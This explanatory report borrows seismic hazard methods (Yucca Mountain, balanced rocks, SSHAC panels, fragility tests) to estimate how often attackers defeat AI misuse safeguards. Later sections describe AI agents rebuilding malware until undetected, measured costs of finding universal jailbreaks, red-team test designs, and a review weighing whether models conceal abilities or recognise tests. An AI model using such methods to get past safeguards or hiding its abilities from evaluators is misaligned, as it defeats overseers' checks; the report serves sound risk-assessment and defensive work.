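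*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports results that were hard to believe: a peak acceleration of 3 g at a yearly chance of one in a million, 6 g at one in 10 million and 11 g at one in 100 million. At the last of these levels, the ground would move at up to 13 m/s, whereas the fastest ground movement ever recorded in an earthquake is about 2 to 3 m/s. The cause was that the bell curve used to describe how shaking varies between similar earthquakes has no upper end, so the calculated shaking keeps getting stronger as the yearly chance falls.

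The analysts were asking for the strongest shaking in 1,000 or 2,000 large earthquakes, because such earthquakes occur on the nearby faults only once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. That is a more reasonable question than a chance of 1 in 100 million a year makes it sound, given that the mountain is only about 10 million years old, but it is still far beyond the data.

Hanks and colleagues describe a five-year research programme that looked for limits elsewhere. One limit came from the strength of rock. Researchers modelled an earthquake that released all the stress on the main fault, and found that the ground could move at no more than 3.6 m/s if the rock yielded, or 5.8 m/s if it didn't. These results rule out 13 m/s over any length of time.

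Other limits came from things that strong shaking would have destroyed. Precariously balanced rocks stand on the mountain's western slope. If shaking strong enough to topple a rock occurs at a yearly rate p, the chance that the rock is still standing after T years is:

P(standing) = exp(−pT)

A precarious rock's chance of still standing falls to 5% when its yearly toppling rate multiplied by the number of years it has been precarious is about 3. A rock that has been precarious for 70,000 years is therefore hard to reconcile with a toppling rate above 3/70,000 per year, or about once in 23,000 years. For one stack of rocks, called Tripod, researchers had to lower the 1998 average hazard curve by a factor of 22 to 27 to give the stack a 5% chance of surviving.

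This evidence depends on how long the rocks have been precarious, which is uncertain because erosion may have worn away their support only recently. If Tripod and its neighbours have been precarious for only 15,000 years, the minimum estimate, they are no longer clearly inconsistent with the 1998 curve. Stronger evidence comes from inside the mountain, where gas left fragile cavities in the volcanic rock about 12.8 million years ago. Laboratory tests on rock samples showed how much distortion would visibly damage the cavities. Because the cavities are undamaged, Hanks and colleagues think it unlikely that the ground there has ever moved faster than 1 to 2 m/s.

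They concluded that the 1998 curve was too high, even for much more common shaking. But they found no justification for cutting off the bell curve at two or three standard deviations. In the earlier misuse example, a 10,000-hour limit on attacks greatly lowered the design level. By the standard set at Yucca Mountain, a developer would need a reason for that limit, such as a shortage of people with the necessary skills, and it would not be enough that nobody has seen a longer attack.

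The formula for the balanced rocks also shows that a short record without a disaster proves little. If capable AI models have been in wide use for three years without causing a catastrophe, the same 5% rule excludes only rates above about one catastrophe a year. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues set a target of one in ten million a year, and a clean record would have to last 30 million years to support that target by itself.

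### The sizes of terrorist attacks

Researchers have tried to estimate the frequency of rare attacks in a similar way. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They asked how surprising it was that the attack in New York on 11 September 2001 killed at least 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack.

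Among attacks that killed ten or more people, the number of deaths approximately followed a power law. In the fitted curve, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer (k = 1.4 in the notation of the hazard curve). Lognormal and stretched exponential distributions fitted about equally well over the range of the data, but both fall faster than a power law in the far tail.

Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack, drew thousands of random samples from the rest and fitted each distribution to every sample. They calculated the chance of at least one attack that large in the 40 years. It was 11% with the lognormal, 19% with the stretched exponential and 30% or 35% with the power law, depending on whether they fixed the point where the tail began. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. This is useful for setting a design-basis threat because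 it means that an attack several times larger than any before it need not be an outlier.

Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied much more. The table gives the chance of at least one attack of that size in the decade under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks each year.

| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (about the level of 1998–2002) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
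| 2,000 (about the level of 2007) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The range from 4% to 94% comes partly from the choice of distribution, but mostly from the number of attacks, which rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A forecaster in 1999 who assumed a steady rate would have greatly underestimated later attacks. Paddock (2013, *Editorial*) notes that other statisticians questioned both the model of the tail and the assumption that attacks are independent and come from the same distribution.

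The records also omit prevented attacks, so, as Clauset and Woodard point out, their probabilities depend on the security measures of the time. Deaths also measure the harm an attack did, not the effort behind it. A weak attack on an unprotected target can kill more people than a strong attack on a well-defended one. The fitted curve therefore combines hazard with fragility, and a developer can't use it as a hazard curve for attackers.

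### What AI misuse reports contain

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In another, criminals stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

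These cases show that certain kinds of attacker exist and what they can do with a model. A developer that left state-linked groups out of its design-basis threat for misuse would have to reconsider. Anthropic also found that individuals and small groups had sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. A scale such as RAND's, which ranks attackers partly by number of people, may therefore understate what a lone professional can do.

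However, the report cannot be used to estimate a rate. Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A seismologist could not fit the Gutenberg-Richter relation to a list of the year's ten most interesting earthquakes. The report also gives no denominator, such as the total number of attempts or users, and it includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

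Absences in the attack record are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain the absence, but attackers may also have preferred older models, had less time to try the new ones, or escaped detection. The balanced rocks are better evidence because anyone can see that they are still standing.

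There is even less evidence about theft of model weights, which is not one of the seven areas. The closest area is illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers without permission. Almost all the cases involve people using a model against someone else, so they are of little help in estimating how often anyone tries to steal one.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. Publishing the predictions in advance avoids the bias of picking a town to study because an earthquake has already hit it. The first attack could show that a prediction about methods was wrong, but a single attack would reveal very little about how many to expect per year.

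### Counting attacks on AI safeguards

With better reporting, AI records could support estimates of the low-effort end of the hazard curve, where attempts are common enough to count, and might also help estimate the slope, k. If effort follows a power law, the standard error of k is roughly k divided by the square root of the number of attacks. Telling a k of 1 from a k of 0.5 with reasonable confidence would therefore take about 16 attacks. In the invented misuse example, attacks of 100 hours or more occur once every two years, so one developer would need about 32 years to record 16 of them.

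Ten developers with similar experience could pool their records and have 16 attacks on record in about three years. A single developer could instead count every attack of an hour or more. If k is 1, it would record about 50 a year and reach 16 in four months. But including short attacks gives the right slope for long ones only if both follow the same law. In the terrorism data, the power law held only above about ten deaths, and even with many hundreds of attacks in the tail, Clauset and Woodard could not tell which distribution was correct.

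Developers could make their records much more useful by reporting:

- every confirmed attempt above a fixed level of effort, including failures, with an estimate of the hours spent;
- how many people used each model and for how long, so that analysts can turn counts into rates;
- when monitoring began and when it changed, so that a better detector does not look like a rise in attacks;
- common labels for known groups, so that an attacker who tries five developers counts as one attacker and five attempts.

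Developers also need to estimate how many attacks they miss. A developer could have testers carry out 100 realistic attacks without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches 40 of these and has also found 60 real attacks, a first estimate of the true number of real attacks is 60/0.4, or 150. Real attackers may hide better than testers, in which case the true number is higher.

Publishing some of this, particularly the detection rate, would help attackers, as would publishing the secret number of attackers in the nuclear rule. Developers could instead give the full figures to a government body, which could combine them and publish totals. Even with complete totals, experts would still have to judge how likely the longest and best-funded attacks are, because there are too few of them to estimate a rate.

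## Expert judgement: how panels handle uncertain hazard curves

In the 1980s, two groups of scientists estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and at some sites their estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more. The US Geological Survey had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that an earthquake like the 1886 Charleston earthquake might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Large earthquakes are too rare there to estimate their frequency from the records, so both groups had to ask experts.

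Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, produced hazard curves for 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organisation, covered most of the same sites. In a 1997 review, the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reported that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of hazard, but that Livermore's rates were consistently higher. Hanks (1997) found in *Imperfect science* that for several sites the mean estimates differed by at least a factor of 100, which is the difference between a given level of shaking once in 1,000 years and once in 100,000 years.

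The medians were closer. Hanks thought they generally agreed, although Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the National Research Council illustrated. The means were further apart because Livermore's experts disagreed more than EPRI's did, and an average of numbers that span several orders of magnitude depends mostly on the largest ones.

Livermore's first investigation, in 1987, found three technical reasons why the groups' answers differed. The groups had counted earthquakes from different minimum magnitudes, used different models of ground motion, and treated local soil differently. Analysts got similar results from the computer programs when they used the same inputs, so the differences came from the inputs. The investigation did not explain why competent people had chosen such different ones.

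The groups had also consulted their experts differently. Livermore questioned experts one by one and combined their answers. EPRI put its earth scientists into teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models. According to the US Department of Energy (1992), Livermore had more ground-motion models and a much wider range of opinion. One of Livermore's ground-motion experts had an extreme effect on the results, particularly at sites on rock. Researchers at Livermore later concluded that the gap's underlying cause was how they had elicited the experts' views. After they accounted for this, the two groups' means differed only by small factors.

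### A logic tree with three curves

A hypothetical logic tree shows how one opinion can have so much influence. Suppose experts propose three hazard curves for a site, all power laws with k = 2, and analysts weight them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Curve | Weight | Yearly rate of shaking above 0.3 g | Weight × rate | Shaking with a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.00002 | 0.000008 | 0.13 g |
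| B | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.30 g |
| C | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 1.34 g |
| Mean | | 0.000258 | | 0.48 g |

The mean rate is the sum of the fourth column. It is higher than the rates on curves A and B, which together hold 90% of the weight. Curve C contributes 78% of the mean with only 10% of the weight.

If the analysts dropped C and scaled up the other two weights, the 1-in-10,000 shaking would fall from 0.48 g to 0.24 g. If they instead raised C's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 by taking 0.1 from B, it would rise to 0.63 g. Including one expert can therefore double a plant's design level, and a small change in that expert's weight can raise it by about another third.

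Real curves usually spread apart as the shaking gets stronger, because fewer records constrain them. The highest curve therefore accounts for a larger share of the mean at the levels of strong shaking that matter for nuclear plants.

### Designing to the mean or to a percentile

After the 1980s studies, some people avoided the problem by using medians. The Department of Energy considered them stable estimates of the hazard at a site. Savy, who worked on the Livermore study, recommended the median curves for a design review of a fusion reactor at Princeton.

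McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in 2005 for designing to the mean hazard curve. The case for the mean is that an owner who wants to know the chance of exceeding the design level, given everything the experts believe, has to count every branch in proportion to its weight. Also, putting the mean curve into the failure-rate integral once gives the same answer as calculating a failure rate for each branch and averaging the results by weight, but using the median curve does not.

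In the same year, Abrahamson and Bommer argued for choosing a percentile. A percentile changes less than the mean when an extreme branch changes. It also makes the degree of caution an explicit choice, because an owner can state that the design uses, for example, the 85th percentile. The mean does not correspond to a fixed percentile, and in the invented tree it lies above the 90th.

But a percentile can be stable because it leaves out information. In the invented tree, the median and the 85th percentile are both curve B, at 0.30 g. Neither would change if the rate on curve C were ten times higher. An owner who used either would disregard a one-in-ten chance that strong shaking is 20 times more common than B implies. For a plant whose failure could kill many people, the mean is the better default, provided someone has checked whether C's one-tenth weight is justified.

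### Separating advocates from evaluators

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to make that check. Its seven members included Allin Cornell. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee's report, concluded that many of the major pitfalls in a hazard study are procedural rather than technical. It recommended that analysts represent the range of views that informed specialists could legitimately hold, and how credible each view is, without expecting experts to reach a consensus.

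The current version of the procedure, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), describes this aim as capturing the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs between its upper and lower limits. To get there, the procedure gives people separate roles:

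- Resource experts present data impartially, including its gaps and errors.
- Proponents argue for a particular model and defend it when others challenge it.
- Evaluators question both groups, then build the logic tree and justify its weights.
- Reviewers follow the study from the start. They check that the evaluators considered all the relevant views and gave reasons for their weights, but they do not have to agree with the weights.

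People can change roles if everyone present knows about it. An evaluator might spend one session as a proponent and then go back to being impartial. NRC reports that some experts who did this pointed out weaknesses in their own models, and a few recommended against using those models.

Under this procedure, the expert behind curve C would have to defend it before the evaluators gave it any weight. The sponsors of the 1997 report wanted to be able to reduce an outlier's weight if it persisted, because strict equal weighting can let one outlier determine the result. NRC goes further and tells evaluators not to give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to appear inclusive. As the invented tree shows, even a small weight on a very high curve can have a large effect on the result.

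A study can follow the procedure at any of four levels.

| Level | Evaluators | Reviewers | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | About two | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team | Two or more | Individual conversations |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Four to seven | Workshops |
| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, each with its own logic tree | Four to seven | Workshops |

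A Level 3 study has three workshops. At the first, resource experts help the evaluators identify the available data and the issues that most affect the hazard. At the second, proponents of rival models debate them. The evaluators then build a preliminary logic tree, and an analyst calculates which branches matter most. At the third workshop, the reviewers challenge the tree before the evaluators finish it. In a Level 4 study, a facilitator also interviews the experts separately and combines their trees, often with equal weights. The NRC considers the two levels equally reliable. Since the Fukushima disaster, every American nuclear plant has had a Level 3 study to draw on.

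The procedure is also meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from a number they already know and adjust it too little. Suppose the owner has already chosen a reactor design that can withstand 0.3 g. Evaluators who know this may drift towards a hazard curve that lets the design pass. NRC therefore suggests that analysts hide the actual accelerations early in a study, for instance by dividing them all by the value from a base case. The evaluators can then see which disagreements matter without knowing whether the reactor passes.

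### What the weights can hide

The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove a panel has captured the full range of defensible views, so confidence has to come from the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement. Careful panels can still be wrong, as the Yucca Mountain specialists were.

STRUCTURE magazine's *Myth of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* objects to the whole approach, arguing that uncertainty grows as analysts include more opinions, when scientific progress ought to reduce it. This is only partly fair, because if the extra opinions are defensible, the uncertainty already existed and the earlier, narrower result was overconfident. Ake, of the NRC, warns that failing to capture this uncertainty can bias the mean hazard.

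A better objection is that a weight can make ignorance look like knowledge. Evaluators might give a model a weight of 0.1 because years of evidence count against it, or because they had no idea and had to write something down. The second case is an example of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities to put into it. Budnitz and colleagues suggested that when experts find fixed weights artificial, the person who combines their views could "weigh" them less rigidly. Analysts can also show how the design level changes under several sets of weights. Arbitrary weights do little harm if the level barely changes, but whoever chooses it needs to know if it doubles.

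### A survey of AI experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much ordinary polling can achieve. Researchers from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, invited 379 experts to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 did. Roughly equal shares came from academia, government, companies and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

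| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used to train a model. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.97, almost a quarter of the width of the scale. Answers also seemed to vary by employer. Participants from the private sector averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.33.

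Two of the results are relevant to design-basis threats. Of nine ways to justify a threshold, the most popular was to base capability thresholds on threat models, which describe how someone could use an AI system to cause harm. Of seven possible difficulties, participants agreed least that risk thresholds from other industries do not apply to AI.

Schuett and colleagues asked for opinions about policy, so the answers contain no attack rates from which to build a hazard curve. A participant in the accompanying public consultation doubted that anyone could produce one, objecting that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". In 1985, seismologists in the eastern United States could have made much the same objection about earthquakes.

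The survey has some of SSHAC's features, although it was not meant to be a hazard study. Outside researchers checked the statements for bias and clarity, and the consultation let 45 people raise views that the statements had missed. But participants answered separately, as Livermore's experts had. No proponent had to defend a view in front of the others, no evaluators assessed which answers were well reasoned, and no review panel followed the work throughout. If Schuett and colleagues had asked for attack rates in this way, a few very high answers could have dominated the mean.

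### A hazard panel for attackers

An AI panel would need a narrower question, such as how many attacks of more than 1,000 hours a developer should expect on its misuse safeguards each year. Fraud investigators, intelligence analysts and the developers' monitoring teams could act as resource experts. One proponent might argue that long attacks are very rare because few people have the skill, and another might argue that AI agents will soon make them cheap. The evaluators would turn these arguments into logic-tree branches that give the hazard curve different slopes.

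The three slopes in the earlier misuse example gave very different design levels. Suppose a panel gives them the same weights as the three earthquake curves, and the target is still 0.01 successful attacks a year. The median strength m must then satisfy:

0.4 R₂(m) + 0.5 R₁(m) + 0.1 R₀.₅(m) = 0.01

Each R is the failure rate from the earlier formula, 0.5 × (100/m)^k × exp(k²/2), with the slope k shown beside it. The solution is a median strength of about 9,900 hours and a design level of about 2,750 hours.

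| k | Weight | Design level if this slope is right | Average time between successful attacks on the 2,750-hour safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 530 hours | about 2,700 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2,290 hours | about 120 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 89,000 hours | about 18 years |

The panel has turned an unmanageable range into one number that a developer could design for, 2,750 hours, but this design level meets the target only on average. If the slope that the panel weighted at 0.1 is right, attackers will succeed more than five times as often as the developer intended. If the panel had instead given the slopes weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the design level would be about 9,800 hours. A safety case that relied on such a panel should include the last column and the results for other weights, as well as the design level.

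Some of SSHAC's rules would transfer easily to AI. The evaluators should not know how many hours the developer's current safeguards can withstand, for the same reason that seismic evaluators should not know what the reactor can withstand. NRC also prefers that no single organisation dominate the evaluators, and requires reviewers to serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. The split between private-sector participants and everyone else in the survey suggests that AI panels need both rules. The sponsor normally chooses the level of the study because it pays for the work, but in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) recommend that the sponsor and the regulator decide together. An AI developer could also choose the level with its regulator, where one exists.

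The harder problem is how long a study takes. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that the study replacing the 1980s models of earthquake sources took four years. Unlike faults, AI models change a great deal in four years, and Ziosi and colleagues blame this pace for the lack of a stable scientific consensus about AI risk.

A panel on one narrow question should be faster. As a rough guess, six evaluators might each spend 40 days on it, five reviewers 15 days, fifteen outside experts 3 days, and a manager and an analyst 60 days each. That totals 480 days, or a little over two person-years. The NRC suggests at least four working meetings in addition to the three workshops. Held a month apart, these seven meetings would take six months, and writing up the results might take another three. A developer could easily release a stronger model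 in that time.

Seismologists save time in two ways that AI developers could copy. The first is to do the slow part once and share the result. The four-year study produced a model of earthquake sources for the whole central and eastern United States, and each plant can add its own site details in a smaller Level 2 study. AI developers probably face many of the same attackers, so one joint panel could estimate how often each kind attacks, and each developer could then adjust the estimates for its own models and users.

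The second is to update only what has changed. NRC treats a hazard study as a snapshot. When new data arrive, evaluators first run a small Level 1 study to check whether the data matter. If only one component is out of date, they revise it and keep the rest. An AI panel could name in advance the events that would trigger such a check, such as a confirmed attack longer than any on record. It could leave testers to assess the strength of the safeguards.

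## Tests: how much attack AI safeguards withstand

Even if a panel could say how often attackers spend 1,000 hours on a safeguard, the developer would still need a fragility curve to know how many of those attackers succeed. To get fragility curves, earthquake engineers build a wall, a frame or occasionally a whole house on a shake table and increase the shaking until the structure fails. Hydraulic pistons move the table to imitate a recorded earthquake.

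A large specimen is expensive and can collapse only once, so engineers run few of these tests and use them mainly to check a computer model of the structure. They then subject the model to dozens of recorded earthquakes, scaling each one up until the simulated building collapses. If the building collapses at or below 1 g in two of 20 recordings, and at or below 2 g in ten of them, the fragility curve passes through 10% at 1 g and 50% at 2 g, like the curve for the invented building on Baker's one-fault site. Simulations miss some weaknesses, such as poor workmanship, so engineers usually widen the curve to allow for them.

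Developers and outside institutes test a misuse safeguard by recruiting a red team of people who try to defeat it. Each tester is the equivalent of a recorded earthquake. If 20 testers each spend up to 100 hours on a safeguard and six defeat it, its chance of failure at 100 hours is about 30% for people like them. The developer can repeat the test many times because an attack on software doesn't destroy it. But while an engineer can double every acceleration in a recording to simulate stronger shaking, a developer can only learn what a tester would achieve in 1,000 hours by paying for all 1,000.

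### The AI Security Institute's method

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards and a template of questions for developers to answer. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom are AISI researchers, apply these principles to an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025).

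The developer first sets a limit on how much expected harm the AI assistant may add each year. It also describes the attacker, who in the example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This description is a narrow design-basis threat. It leaves out experts because the developer claims, based on tests of the model's abilities, that the assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices. If a later model could also help experts, the developer would need a new case.

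Next, the hypothetical developer lists its safeguards. Besides the usual refusal training and filters, it checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses, and updates its defences every day.

Specialists then write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need, and each red-team tester tries to get the assistant to answer them. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result for each tester is a curve that shows how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after each hour of effort.

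The developer tests some safeguards separately. In the main test nobody is banned, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team works out the size of the penalty by measuring how long the identity checks delay someone who wants a new account. Structural engineers likewise test parts of a building separately, such as the joints of a steel frame. In both cases, adding up the separate results could mislead if the parts behave differently together.

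After combining the testers' curves and extending them to longer efforts, the developer puts them into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It calculates the expected yearly harm R:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) is the probability density of the time t that people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. Without D, this is the same failure-rate integral as before, with a and f(t) describing the hazard and p(t) the fragility. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

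Safeguards act as a delay in the model. Someone who makes Q requests a week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests of an AI system without safeguards. Getting past safeguards adds E(r) weeks, so the same person reaches the same chance of success that much later.

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 20 attempts a year, and a tenth of the people who finish the work succeed. An unprotected assistant cuts the work from 50 weeks to 10, and the red team's results imply that the safeguards add 20 weeks.

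| Situation | Weeks needed | Share of people who persist that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 30 | 5% | 0.1 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.08 successes a year, compared with 0.78 for the unprotected one. If 15% of people, rather than 5%, would persist for 30 weeks, the safeguarded assistant would add 0.28 a year with the same safeguards. The red team measures only the 20-week delay. The developer has to get the third column by surveying experts on criminal and terrorist behaviour, which brings back the difficulties of expert panels.

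Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. This would understate the danger if the assistant let a novice do something they couldn't have done alone in any amount of time.

Safeguards can also weaken after release, when far more people look for ways past them. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example parameters, risk took three months to cross the acceptable level, because each attempt takes a long time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number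 of attempts, which seems optimistic if news of it spreads. They also warn that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when harm follows within days.

### Published measurements of effort

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's experts have defeated the safeguards of every system they have tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies attributes to engineering work on the safeguards. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not much harder to defeat.

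In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost less than $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

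The strongest safeguards therefore seem to have improved a lot, but $14,000 is less than half of what the novice in the example safety case might have. The comparison is rough because FAR.AI's figures are the cost of searching with its own automated tools. The figures are also for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

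Nobody can directly compare AISI's hours with FAR.AI's dollars, and neither set of figures is a fragility curve. A time of 7 hours might mean that every tester needed about 7 hours, or that one needed 2 and another 40. The difference matters because a universal jailbreak can spread, and if it does, the safeguard withstands only as much effort as the fastest attacker needed. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, to compare them between models, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

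### When nobody breaks the safeguard

A test in which every attacker fails is weaker evidence than it appears. In the earlier misuse example with k = 1, the safeguard had to have at most a 10% chance of failing against a 2,290-hour attack. If the chance were exactly 10%, the probability that n independent attacks all fail would be 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 29. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguard meets its design level, the developer would therefore need 29 failed attacks of 2,290 hours each, a total of about 66,000 hours, or 33 person-years.

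Passing a short test is weak evidence that a safeguard would withstand a much longer attack. If testers have the same small chance of success in every hour, N hours without a success rule out any rate above about 3/N an hour, by the formula that Hanks and colleagues applied to balanced rocks. After 1,000 hours without a success, the true rate could still be one success every 333 hours, and at that rate a 2,290-hour attack would almost certainly succeed. It is also doubtful that the rate is constant. A hundred testers with ten hours each are a poor substitute for one tester with a thousand, because people who work on one target for months learn about it.

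The limit of 3/N also applies only to attackers like the testers. If real attackers found weaknesses ten times as fast, 1,000 hours of testing without a success would rule out only rates above one success every 33 hours. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that misuse tests work only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that this is extremely hard in practice.

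Clymer and colleagues try to meet this condition by having the developer hire testers with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them large sums for success, and give them at least as much information as a novice would have. The testers must not own shares in the company or have any other reason to go easy on it. This could work when the attacker is a novice, but it would be much harder if the design-basis threat included a state intelligence agency, because few developers could hire a more skilled team than the agency has.

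### How much AI helps novices

A safeguard is needed only if the unprotected model would be useful to an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of misuse safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to help an attacker. In the other, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and relies on safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability case for cyberattacks.

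Trials with novices can test an inability claim directly, because they measure the gap between the first two rows of the table above. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory study in this group, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The participants had little previous laboratory experience, with the two groups averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 when scored on it. AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

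A trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI had an effect. Suppose 10% of novices could complete the tasks without AI and 20% with it (invented figures). A trial with about 76 people in each group would detect that doubling only about four times in ten. For a developer who wants to show that a model is harmless, the useful number is the largest effect the trial can rule out.

A trial of computer-based work, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had a very different result. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and often brought them near or above the level of human experts. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The exception was a set of long virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well.

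The two results are compatible because answering questions and writing code depend on knowledge that a model can supply in text, whereas laboratory work also takes hands-on practice. An attacker would probably need both, so the laboratory trial is closer to the real danger. But it tested models from mid-2025, and a later model might diagnose failed experiments better or plan the work in a way that needs less skill. There is already some sign of this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has strong biological safeguards for that reason. The statement gives no figures, so outsiders cannot compare these trials with the published ones.

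An inability case based on novice trials therefore holds only until a substantially better model is released. A trial with human volunteers takes a long time to organise, so its results may be out of date when they appear.

### An outside judgement of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about a different danger, that its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Its eight numbered claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal (claim 1) and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed (claim 3). Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

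In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

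A building inspector might similarly think a house will probably stand because the area has few earthquakes, while doubting the owner's calculations of its strength. Those calculations couldn't be relied on for the same house in San Francisco. If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion held for the models of last summer, but the argument for it would get weaker as models became more capable. A reviewer who reported only whether they agreed with the conclusion would have left this out.

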